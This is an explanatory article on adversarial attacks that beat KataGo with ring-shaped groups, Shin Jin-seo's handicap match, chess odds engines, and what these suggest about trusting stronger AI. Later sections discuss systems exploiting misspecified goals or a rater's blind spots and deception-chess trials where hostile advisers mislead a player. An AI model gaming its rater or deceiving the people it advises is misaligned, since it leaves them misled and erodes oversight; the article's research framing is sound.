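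A participant in RobertJasiek's thread mentions a weaker player, a 5-kyu amateur (an ordinary club player), who also reported beating KataGo this way. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on another Go server's forum, someone suggested opening a new account and using the trick to see how fast the account would reach the top rank.

Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The attacking program had trained only against KataGo, and its search modelled every opponent as KataGo, but it still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, an engine that had beaten leading professionals 20–0. Those rates are low, but a novice-level player should never win such a game. People have since used the method by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt.

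### Why would an engine misjudge a ring?

Wu's explanation starts with the engines' convolutional networks, in which each point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours in each layer. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone over many layers. In another forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go* (luigi), Wu compares this to walking along the group in every direction and counting until it ends.

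Because a ring has no end, the count can go around it repeatedly, so a ring with four liberties might be counted as having eight or twelve. KataGo would then evaluate it as too safe to need defending. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that the simple method works for more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so training did little to make KataGo learn the harder one.

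The best evidence for this explanation comes from edited positions. In the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports that breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the fight unchanged removes KataGo's misjudgement across many positions. Surrounding a group without closing the ring does not cause the error. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could confirm that it was wrong about whether the ring itself would survive.

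Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal responses to pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. Two or three components in layer 26, out of about 40, reacted strongly to the difference. Retraining KataGo on rings changed the same components most.

None of this shows how the network counts. RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had generalised without taking it apart, and Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" Elsewhere, Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the main reason for the blind spot was a convolutional network combined with too few examples of rings. Researchers could test each part of this explanation by giving an engine more examples and by using another type of network.

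### More examples, and new attackers

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won, even against very short searches. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the new version, and the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, by which time Wu had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. These are the results, including those of Wang and colleagues for the first two versions:

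| KataGo version | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with longer search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

KataGo did not necessarily get worse after May 2023, even though the attackers' win rates rose, because each version faced a different attacker and some training runs turn out better than others. Each win rate is only a lower bound on how often an attacker trained against that version could beat it. The attackers also became more specialised. The one trained against the May 2023 version won only 56 percent of its games against the 2022 version, which the previous attacker had beaten almost every time.

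Tseng and colleagues found one attack that did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, apparently because it evaluates the position as if it could capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift attack" beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It worked less well against longer searches, probably because the trap is only a few moves deep.

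### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on hand-picked positions protects an engine only against attacks that somebody already knows. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. They trained KataGo until it resisted the latest attacker, then trained the attacker further to beat the new KataGo, and did this nine times.

Each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, provided it searched at least 16 positions per move, because its training data still included the old games. A participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that the contest might instead go on forever, with KataGo learning to avoid rings in one corner, then forgetting this as it learned to avoid them in the next corner the attacker tried.

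But KataGo did not learn to handle rings in general. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter of the final version's compute, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its rings differed from earlier ones mainly in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human, since the defender can capture the inside group in every case.

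The repeated rounds did give some protection. Another attacker, trained separately with 5 percent of the final version's compute, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo. The 2022 version beat the final one in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits, an advantage of about 115 Elo points.

### A different type of network

In a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, every point on the board can exchange information with every other point within a single layer, so the network does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. If convolution were the whole cause, a transformer should evaluate rings correctly.

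Tseng and colleagues trained a Go transformer by self-play. *Vision transformer*, the team's online summary, rates it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it won 78 percent of games, even at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 percent at 512 visits, far more than would be expected of a novice.

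Convolution is therefore not necessary for the flaw. Wu's other suspected cause, too few examples of rings, is still plausible, since a transformer trained on few rings would also have little chance to learn how to judge them. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never discover such positions. However, their transformer had much less training than KataGo, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem.

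A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better in a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on human games. Using 24 of the original attacker's games, they found that the attack's chance of success was 70 percent against a purely convolutional network and 24 percent against the mixed one. The mixed network also recognised ladders correctly 80 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. But nobody had trained an attacker against it, and KataGo's history shows that an engine can resist an old attack and still lose to a new one.

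### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has begun to switch to transformers. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training them and many bug fixes, but no change aimed at ring-shaped groups. In August, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the game-review site had switched to KataGo's new transformer network and reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

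Neither announcement includes a test against cyclic attacks, and the most recent results appear to be for the May 2024 version. KataGo may have improved a great deal since then, through its new network and more training on rings. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested was still vulnerable, so the new network alone is not enough reason to think the blind spot is gone. To find out, someone would have to train a new attacker against the 2026 network.

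### Why had professionals not found it?

Professionals had been able to study with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Wu had already noticed in 2020 or 2021 that several engines misjudged "two-headed dragons", ring-shaped groups that can live with eyes that would not normally count. The attacker discovered how to create such positions in game after game against an engine that was otherwise far stronger.

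People could judge the positions without a machine. Once the ring is on the board, a beginner can often find the move that saves it. The hard part was thinking of aiming for a ring at all, since a player has to accept a hopeless-looking position for a hundred moves or more. A professional who tried this once or twice and failed would probably have concluded that it was a bad idea.

KataGo stopped being instrumentally efficient relative to Pelrine when he learned the trick, because he then knew a better strategy, although the program itself had not changed. It is also not epistemically efficient relative to anyone who knows about the flaw, because they can predict that it will overrate the safety of a ring of stones.

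Tseng and colleagues propose a related standard they call human robustness. An engine meets it if even an all-knowing observer could find no moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably and deliberately do much better. KataGo fails because a person called in at the right moment would save the ring, though in a real game nobody tells the person when to step in.

### How much do rare errors matter?

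Wang and colleagues conclude that very strong average play does not guarantee good worst-case play. The title *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* makes a stronger claim, and some participants in the discussion objected to it. They pointed out that a training run with a large computing budget had found the strategy and people merely carried it out. One compared this to querying a simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw, and doubted whether someone who then won could really claim to have beaten him.

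That is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but KataGo's error is just as serious. The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out that he would learn from a defeat and would be very unlikely to fall into the same trap 14 times in 15 games, as JBXKata005 did.

Another reply is that such positions almost never arise naturally. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* includes Wu's estimate that fewer than 0.1 percent of games contain a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. A notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and Go commentators treat it as news. Suppose a professional reviews 1,000 games a year, one of which contains such a ring, and KataGo misjudges half of all rings. The professional would meet this error about once every two years.

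Because rings are rare, someone who uses KataGo to study openings or review games has little reason to worry about them. Their rarity offers no protection in a contest, because an opponent who knows the trick can create a ring in almost every game. Rarity also protects less well against errors that nobody has identified yet, such as the gift attack before 2024, because a reviewer would not know which positions to double-check. A player who sees a large ring, by contrast, can easily count its liberties by hand, whatever KataGo's evaluation is.

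## How large a head start does a top professional need?

A strong amateur beat KataGo because it misjudged ring-shaped groups, but in ordinary play the best professionals have almost no chance against it in an even game. Handicap games, in which the weaker side gets a head start, are therefore a better measure of the gap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo after starting with two extra stones on the board.

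### Why even games stop being informative

Suppose a professional loses 100 even games in a row to an engine. By the Elo formula, this would happen about 37 percent of the time if the engine were 800 points stronger, and about 90 percent of the time if it were 1,200 points stronger. The losses therefore rule out a small gap, but they are only weak evidence about whether the gap is 800 points or 1,200.

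A head start lets the weaker player win some games, and organisers can adjust it until both sides win about equally often. Its size then measures the gap in skill in a unit that players understand. Go suits this method because stones can be converted into points. If 6.5 points is fair compensation for moving second, having the move at the start is worth 6.5 points to either player. An extra turn is worth twice that, or 13 points, because it takes this advantage from one player and gives it to the other. A player who begins with two stones has the first-move advantage plus one extra turn, which makes 19.5 points.

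Estimates for the Seoul match were slightly lower. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts Shin's head start at about 17 points. The Chinese news site Guancha, drawing on the Korean agency Yonhap, puts it at 18.5.

### Guesses about the god of Go

Long before AlphaGo, professionals liked to discuss how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect opponent, whom they called the god of Go. They usually guessed two or three, and perhaps one more if their life depended on the game. The Japanese champion Fujisawa Hideyuki estimated more humbly that if the god of Go knew 100 things about the game, he himself knew about six. Both estimates could be right, because a player can miss most of the best ideas and still lose only about a point each time.

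Nobody can test these guesses directly, and "perfect play" is ambiguous in a handicap game. If two stones are enough for Black to win against the best replies, every White move loses. A perfect player who cared only about winning would then have no reason to prefer a difficult move to a blunder. A perfect player who also tried to keep the losing margin small would gain every point the human's mistakes gave away, and would soon be ahead if those points exceeded the value of the handicap.

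### Handicap games before 2026

In 2017 DeepMind said that AlphaGo Master could give three stones to the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. That figure came from games between two related programs, and a program trained on games against related programs may be especially good at exploiting their weaknesses, so the figure doesn't show that Master could give Lee himself three stones.

Games against people soon showed that two stones might not be enough. In January 2018 the Chinese engine FineArt gave two stones to Ke Jie and beat him.

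In December 2019 Lee Sedol played his farewell match against HanDol, a program by the Korean company NHN. In the first and third games he received two stones but gave HanDol 7.5 points, which left him a head start of roughly 11 or 12 points. He won the first game after HanDol blundered early in a fight, then lost the second game, which was even, and the third. His one win in two handicap games is weak evidence that the terms were about right, because HanDol's blunder would probably have lost it that game with a smaller handicap too.

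Shin had played HanDol that January, aged 18, and was the fifth professional to lose to it. Aju News quotes him as saying it would be "a little difficult for my generation" to win, even with hard work. He thought the program's judgement was much better than his own.

### Seoul, July 2026

Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. He told the Busan Ilbo, a Korean newspaper, that he had expected a hard match even with it and that it felt like facing a wall, but he grew more confident as he prepared. He worked on his strategy for more than a month, according to the column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026).

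The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus overtime at 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not compute during his turns. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Even with these limits, KataGo was far stronger than any human, since four such cards can examine thousands of positions per second.

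Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers meant the stones and the extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. But most people in the Go world thought one win would be a good result for Shin.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

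In the first game, KataGo played an early move that Shin had not expected, and he never recovered. 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, described the defeat as another failure to overcome the "wall" of AI. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after the loss he thought that even one win would be hard.

Shin opened the second game with the Flying Dagger corner sequence. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and for a while he thought he was losing. He calmed himself, found the right reply and played the endgame accurately. The game took about 4 hours and 50 minutes (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). KataGo's roughly 145 moves took at most 48 minutes, so Shin spent at least four hours thinking.

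KataGo changed its opening for the third game, but Shin answered calmly and neither side started a large fight. His attack at move 80 gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. He told the Busan Ilbo that he already felt sure of winning before move 100, because the outlines of the territories were unlikely to change much. He still kept recounting the score until the end.

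### Keeping the board simple

The Flying Dagger is complicated, but it can suit a player who wants a simple game because professionals have studied its main lines in great depth and it fills a large part of the board. Shin could play much of it from preparation, and KataGo then had less open space in which to catch up.

The final margins give a rough idea of how fast KataGo caught up. If Shin started 18.5 points ahead, he lost 14 points of his lead over about 145 turns in game 2, or about 0.1 points per turn. In game 3 he lost 7 points over 110 turns, or about 0.06 per turn. These figures include both his mistakes and the points he deliberately gave up for safety. They leave out game 1, which he resigned, probably after losing more than his whole lead.

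A player who loses a tenth of a point per turn would take 185 turns to lose an 18.5-point lead, which is longer than almost any game. But a player who misreads a fight may lose a group worth 20 points or more, and the whole lead with it. Shin therefore had good reason to accept small losses to avoid fights, even ones he thought he would probably win.

Shin also depended less on guessing KataGo's next moves. A professional can check every way to invade a small, firmly enclosed territory, and the result stays the same however strong the opponent is. A large, loosely held area has too many possible invasions to check, so its owner has to judge its safety by feel, and an invasion by KataGo is itself a reason to doubt that judgement. As territories became settled, Shin could verify more of the score. Vingean uncertainty remained but affected fewer points.

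羊城晚报 reports that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents are almost certain it has an answer ready, which affects their nerves and their choice of strategy. That assumption is usually sound in an even game but less reliable when the engine starts 18 points behind, because a losing program may have nothing better than a gamble. A professional who always assumed KataGo had an answer would sometimes let a bluff succeed. Shin avoided fights, so he had to decide whether to trust the engine's moves less often.

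After the match Shin said he had won by playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, as 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports. That fits his strategy, since the move an engine rates highest may lead to a position that only an engine can handle, and a player with a lead can choose a slightly worse move whose consequences he understands and still be ahead.

### Did a blind spot help him?

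Amateurs had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, but the scores suggest that Shin did not use anything similar. A player who captures a large ring of stones gains dozens of points at once and usually finishes far ahead. Shin finished both of his wins with a smaller lead than he had started with. Accounts of game 3 also describe both sides quietly enclosing territory, which is almost the opposite of a cyclic attack.

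KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger is more suspect, since Wu gave it extra training on that sequence because it had been difficult for engines. But if KataGo had badly misplayed the opening of game 2, Shin's lead should have grown. Instead, KataGo came close enough that he thought he was losing. The result alone cannot rule out a small error in the corner sequence, but a newer engine could check the game record for one.

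### The missing handicap in the headlines

*PC Gamer's Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, an article from September 2026, does not mention Shin's two-stone head start in its headline or opening paragraph. The opening says that on 21 July Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo, but he had already beaten it on 19 July, and Kellin Pelrine had beaten it years earlier without a head start by using the cyclic attack. 천 claims only that Shin was the first to beat KataGo in an official game, and mentions the two stones.

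In an online discussion of the match, CobraCommander quoted a news article's line about the two-stone handicap. Another reader replied that the headline had led them to assume the games were played without one. The mistake matters because only a win without a handicap would have overturned what professionals believe about engines. Shin told the Busan Ilbo that he did not think he had really beaten the AI. He said that games without a handicap are still too hard and that a human who plays as well as possible can barely hold out.

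### How much do three games show?

If Shin had a 30 percent chance of winning each two-stone game, he would still win at least two out of three about 22 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent if his chance were 70 percent. The match therefore makes the higher figure more likely but is far from conclusive. It does show that the best human, with plenty of time, can win with two stones. That was not obvious beforehand, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, according to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which Guancha cites.

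KataGo's estimate would have been a poor guide to Shin's chances, because it assumed that he would protect the lead his two handicap stones gave him as well as KataGo could. At the start of the third game, KataGo put his chance of winning at 99 percent, but he had lost the first game with the same handicap.

KataGo's settings also affect how hard it is to beat at a handicap. An engine whose search treats the opponent as a perfect defender gives little weight to moves that are merely hard to answer. An optional KataGo setting models the opponent as searching less deeply than KataGo does, which helps it when it gives stones. A win against KataGo is therefore a greater achievement with this setting on.

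The match also helps assess the old guesses about the god of Go. If the best player needs about two stones to have an equal chance against KataGo at 20 seconds a move, he would need at least that many against a perfect opponent who played for points, and three or four would be more plausible. But the professionals who made those guesses were weaker than Shin, who has studied with engines for most of his career.

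Shin told 이데일리 that he would like to try less favourable terms next time. He could take two stones and give KataGo a few points in return, as Lee did in 2019. A longer series with the head start adjusted after each game would measure the gap much better than another three games at a fixed handicap.

### Starting a chess game without a knight

In chess, the stronger side can give a head start by removing one of its pieces before the game, which players call giving odds. A player who starts a knight ahead should win even against best play. Grandmasters know how to turn such an advantage into a win against one another.

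Engines also struggled for a long time to overcome a knight handicap. In January 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura 2.5–1.5 in four games with smaller handicaps, such as a pawn or a few free opening moves. But when Komodo gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a knight in a 2020 rapid match, it lost 5–1, even though it was far stronger than him in ordinary chess.

Part of the problem is that minimax search assumes the opponent will always find the best reply. An engine that starts a knight down evaluates every move as losing against best play, and picks the one that loses most slowly. That is often a quiet move that gives the opponent no difficult choices, or an exchange of pieces, which makes the opponent's extra knight more decisive.

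An engine that expects human mistakes chooses differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has two moves:

- After a quiet move, its expected score is 0.03 against the best reply, and almost any sensible reply is good enough.
- After a complicated move, its expected score is only 0.01 against the best reply. But a grandmaster finds that reply 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the game becomes level, with an expected score of 0.50.

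A minimax engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so it values the quiet move at 0.03 and the complicated move at 0.01, and plays the quiet one. An engine that realistically models its opponent allows for a 30 percent chance of a mistake. It values the complicated move at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.50, or about 0.16, and plays that instead. It can then keep setting problems. A grandmaster who solves each one 90 percent of the time will solve ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time.

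Developers can build this into an engine by having it search the opponent's replies less thoroughly than its own moves, or by training it on games that start with a piece missing. But such an engine loses faster if the human finds the right replies.

LeelaPieceOdds, a version of Leela that anyone can play on Lichess, is designed to beat humans despite starting one or more pieces down. One person who has played it found it very frustrating, and constantly felt that they should be winning but had no idea how to use the advantage. The position is in fact winning for a strong enough player, but a human can't tell from the piece count which of several natural moves throws the win away.

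The sensible plan for the human resembles Shin's. Exchanging pieces leaves the engine fewer ways to create complications, and an ending with an extra piece and a few pawns is much easier to calculate than a crowded middlegame. A player can aim for positions that would be worth the same against any opponent. The clearest example is a checkmate in one. A player who sees one has no reason to suspect a hidden plan, because the engine has almost certainly run out of defences.

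Sacrifices are harder to interpret in odds games than in even games. If an engine with several good moves gives up its queen for no visible reason, the sacrifice is probably a trap, because the engine had no need to take the risk. If the engine was already losing, it had little to lose, so the same sacrifice is much weaker evidence of a trap. An engine that starts a knight down is losing from the first move, so its human opponent has more reason than usual to calculate whether the queen can safely be taken.

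## How far do the lessons of Go and chess reach beyond board games?

Players who keep losing to Stockfish soon stop disputing its moves. Writers on artificial intelligence use this experience to argue about future systems that may outperform people at science, business or war. They say a person facing such a system should expect it to do things that look wrong but work, and should doubt any flaw they think they see in it. How far this advice holds depends on how much the wider world resembles a board game, because several features of Go and chess make engines unusually easy to trust.

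### A club player's opinion of a master

Yudkowsky restates the argument in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has reached the "top tier", where players have different strengths and nobody is better overall. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi. Tessa, a young woman, points out that those odds would require a rating of about 2330, which he does not have. Humman loses and attributes the loss to luck.

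Afterwards Humman tells Assi that castling early and breaking up the pawns near his king had looked like a mistake, but that Assi had defended the weaknesses well. In fact Assi had been holding back to make the game last longer. Humman then offers to team up with him, reasoning that two players with different strengths must play better together. Assi declines because he doubts that Humman could knowingly give him good advice. Humman later uses the same reasoning to deny that anything could be more intelligent than a human, and the story ends with tiny robots killing him and Tessa.

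Tessa accepts that Assi may have weaknesses that other masters could exploit. But Humman cannot find them, and she expects that people will be equally unable to find a superintelligent machine's weaknesses. The history of Go partly supports her. Commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake were wrong, and professionals overlooked KataGo's real weakness for years.

The story also gives a reason to be cautious about the comparison. Assi tells Humman that he surely knows many things Assi does not, and that one player can be simply better than another only in "the smaller universe of chess". One reader remarked that nobody seems to argue like Humman about chess, but plenty of people do about superintelligence. A likely reason is that engines have repeatedly beaten people in public, under rules everyone accepts.

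### A goal that everyone knows

People know that Stockfish plays to win. An equally capable program with an unknown goal might play to lose, so no one could predict the result from its ability alone.

Outside games, developers often specify a system's goal imperfectly. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including move 37. They argue that the kind of optimisation that produced move 37 also produces exploits, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. One program, for example, appeared to succeed by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game.

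For an engine, the chance that a strange-looking move works is s / (s + b), where s is its rate of deep surprises and b its rate of strange-looking mistakes. If the goal is uncertain, the formula needs another term. Let m be how often the system does something strange that works, but for a goal its user does not share. Then

chance that the strange action helps the user = s / (s + b + m).

The rates assumed for Deep Blue, one deep surprise in 20 turns and one strange-looking mistake in 2,000, gave a chance of 99 percent. If m is also one in 20, the chance falls to about 50 percent. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, which reduces b, but b was already tiny, and greater skill does not reduce m. The user has good reason to expect such a system to succeed at something, but not necessarily at what the user wanted.

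### Rules that cover everything

Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's designers knew the rules of Go exactly, so the program could plan with them. The board it searched behaved exactly like the real one. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules.

Dean also lists what DeepMind gained by applying these methods to practical problems. MuZero's approach improved YouTube's video compression and the allocation of memory on chips by about 4 percent each. More specialised programs improved chip layout, sorting routines and similar work by 5 to 30 percent. A computer can score attempts at these tasks automatically, so they resemble games more than most human work does. The percentages cannot be compared with Elo points, and they describe one family of methods, not the limits of AI in 2026.

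When a planner has only an approximate model of the world, a long search is weaker evidence for a strange plan than it is in Go. A Go move that still looks good after a million visits has been tested a million times against the real rules. But if the planner's model is wrong somewhere, a thorough search may pick a plan because the error makes it look good.

Outside board games, an observer also knows less about what a system might do. A beginner cannot say which move Stockfish will play, but knows it will be one of perhaps 30 legal ones. Dharna and colleagues describe systems that did things their developers thought they had made impossible. Observers therefore have even more reason to expect surprises outside games, and less reason to be confident that the result will be good.

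### Results that everyone can see

A chess game usually ends within hours, and nobody disputes who won, so the results alone show that Stockfish is stronger than any human. A human player would find it much harder to blame luck for fifty defeats than for one.

A plan whose effects take 20 years to appear offers no such correction. If people judge it by how convincing it sounds, a system can earn a good record by being convincing. An expert can sometimes provide the correction instead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a structural biologist who relies on an AI model's predictions but uses knowledge of experiments and mechanisms to decide which ones are credible. This works only while the biologist's judgement is good enough to catch the model's errors. In 2016, Go professionals' extensive knowledge of the game misled many of them about AlphaGo.

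Mathematicians can sometimes check a machine's work without relying on either its record or their own judgement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. No human has read through its 17 million lines (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). They are written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, which computers check down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean's community certified the proof the next day, and the tests also covered whether the formal statement matched the real hypothesis and whether the proof exploited a bug in Lean (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, *Riemann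 con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a proof checker that is itself formally verified. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026), but mathematicians can be sure that it is. Nobody can check a Go move in the middle of a game this way, because the full tree of possible play, roughly 10 to the power of 360 positions by Dean's estimate, is far too large to search.

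### Repeated games and worst cases

People can also trust engines because they can test them over thousands of games. If an engine plays 1,000 games without losing, it probably loses fewer than 0.3 percent of such games, because an engine that lost more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of going unbeaten for that long.

People cannot measure an error rate for a decision they make only once. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that a laboratory might let an AI system choose routine experiments but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible ones. This makes sense, because mistakes in routine experiments do little harm and show how reliable the system is. But the paper also notes that in chess, human help that improved a weak program's play can become useless or harmful once the program is stronger. Human approval of an irreversible step therefore adds safety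 only if the person can recognise a bad one.

Even a long record supports predictions only about similar conditions. KataGo's record was excellent until researchers trained an opponent to look for its errors. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), whose team carried out that attack, conclude more generally in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that "worst-case robustness" lags behind what AI systems can do in typical situations. They note that a DeepMind team independently found a different way to beat an AlphaZero program of human-expert strength, and take this as strong evidence that the whole AlphaZero approach is vulnerable.

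They advise against using AI systems where security is critical, since attackers there have a reason to search for weaknesses. They also worry about training one AI system on the ratings of another. If the rater has blind spots, the system being trained may get better ratings by exploiting them than by doing the task well.

The Go results show that such weaknesses do not always disappear once a system is strong enough, though they do not prove that every strong system has one. The attack also depended on the conditions of a board game, because the attacker could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it needed and got a clear result each time. A developer can test a copy of its own system in the same way, but someone who faces a stronger system only once has no copy to practise on. KataGo's blind spot therefore gives people more reason to worry about relying on a strong system than to hope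 they can defeat one.

### Does a system have to be better at everything?

In the discussion of efficiency on Arbital, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, questioned whether the concept matters much for safety. He wrote that very few arguments about superintelligence require a system with no errors that people could predict or correct. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. In his view, becoming smarter in every way makes it harder for humans to do anything useful, but it doesn't fundamentally change the safety problem or the system's economic value.

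Christiano added that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. He did not explain why in that comment, but one possible reason is that such a system would not misunderstand anything its user understands. As a first step, he was willing to assume a system whose estimates an average college graduate could not improve on.

Yudkowsky replied that one should expect efficiency from a system with enough cognitive power. The concept is also a short answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will follow some plan when a human can already think of a better one for the same goal. It distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which often persist in mistakes that outsiders can see. Yudkowsky cited superhuman game-playing as one of the precedents that make the idea easy to understand, but agreed that people often assume efficiency when a much weaker assumption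 would support their conclusion.

Evidence from Go supports Christiano on the threshold, since KataGo beats professionals in ordinary even games despite its blind spot. Yudkowsky's rule is still a good default for predicting what a strong system will do, since a player who expects Stockfish to miss a capture they can see will almost always be wrong. His 2025 story also relies on something weaker than efficiency, as Tessa doubts that a machine would have to beat every human at every mental contest, every time, to take over the world.

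### Advisers who may want the player to lose

Stockfish is not designed to deceive its user, so a player who sees a strange evaluation only has to consider whether it is a mistake. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training some chess advisers to help the player win and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind they had.

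An adviser that is probably hostile can still be worth following. Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of ten doors. If there is a 20 percent chance that the adviser is honest, following the advice wins at least 20 percent of the time, while guessing wins 10 percent. A chess player in a nearly hopeless position similarly has little to lose by following the advice, but in a level position one bad recommendation can lose the game.

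Honest advisers would also struggle to win trust, because the best move can look bizarre to a human. An honest adviser may therefore have to choose moves that look strong as well as being strong. It cannot just vouch for itself, because a hostile adviser can say the same things.

In 2023 the LessWrong user Zane organised a version of this experiment with human advisers. *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark's appeal for volunteers on Chess.com, describes the design. An inexperienced player faces a chess program of medium strength and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are secretly trying to make the player lose. The experiment was meant to test whether someone doing AI research with help from a possibly malicious AI could tell good advice from bad.

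| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | rated roughly 850 | new to chess |
| Advisers | roughly 1550 | about 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | roughly 1250 | nominally 1400 on Chess.com, probably less |
| Result | player won | player lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | thought a liar was probably the honest one | was sure that one of the liars was lying |

By the Elo formula, the first player, Alex, would have scored only about 9 percent against that opponent without help. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports that Alex concentrated on judging the suggested moves rather than testing the advisers. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. But at the end he thought there was a 70 percent chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser.

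Aphyer had earned this trust by giving mostly good advice while waiting for a chance to betray him. On move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer thought it was the best move but made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed aphyer and played something quieter, and an engine later showed that the worry was correct. On move 30 Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning endgame. The others found the sacrifice suspicious and Alex rejected it, though he won anyway. Aphyer thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex with 15 more moves, but the opponent collapsed too soon.

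In the second game, the player, Max, was short of time when a lying adviser told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max played it and lost his queen on the next move. He could in principle have seen the danger himself, since the opponent's queen was already attacking his. He had also misunderstood chess notation earlier in the game and thought there was only one liar.

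Alex won while trusting a liar, and Max lost although he said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying. Recognising a dishonest adviser and choosing good moves are therefore partly separate skills. Zane never organised a third game, and two are too few to tell how often either approach works, especially since the opponents were weak and the liars were ordinary club players with little practice at deception. The liars did better in the game with the less experienced player. This worried Zane because the advisers could discuss only general ideas with that player, not concrete lines, and the honest one found it harder to justify good advice.

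Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a method that needed fewer resources, asking readers to judge written arguments between an honest and a lying chess "AI". In one position, a reader who could question both chose the liar's move. The right move would have kept an advantage of about two pawns, while the liar's move gave the opponent a similar advantage. Before learning the answer, the reader guessed that more time for questions could raise their confidence to about 85 percent.

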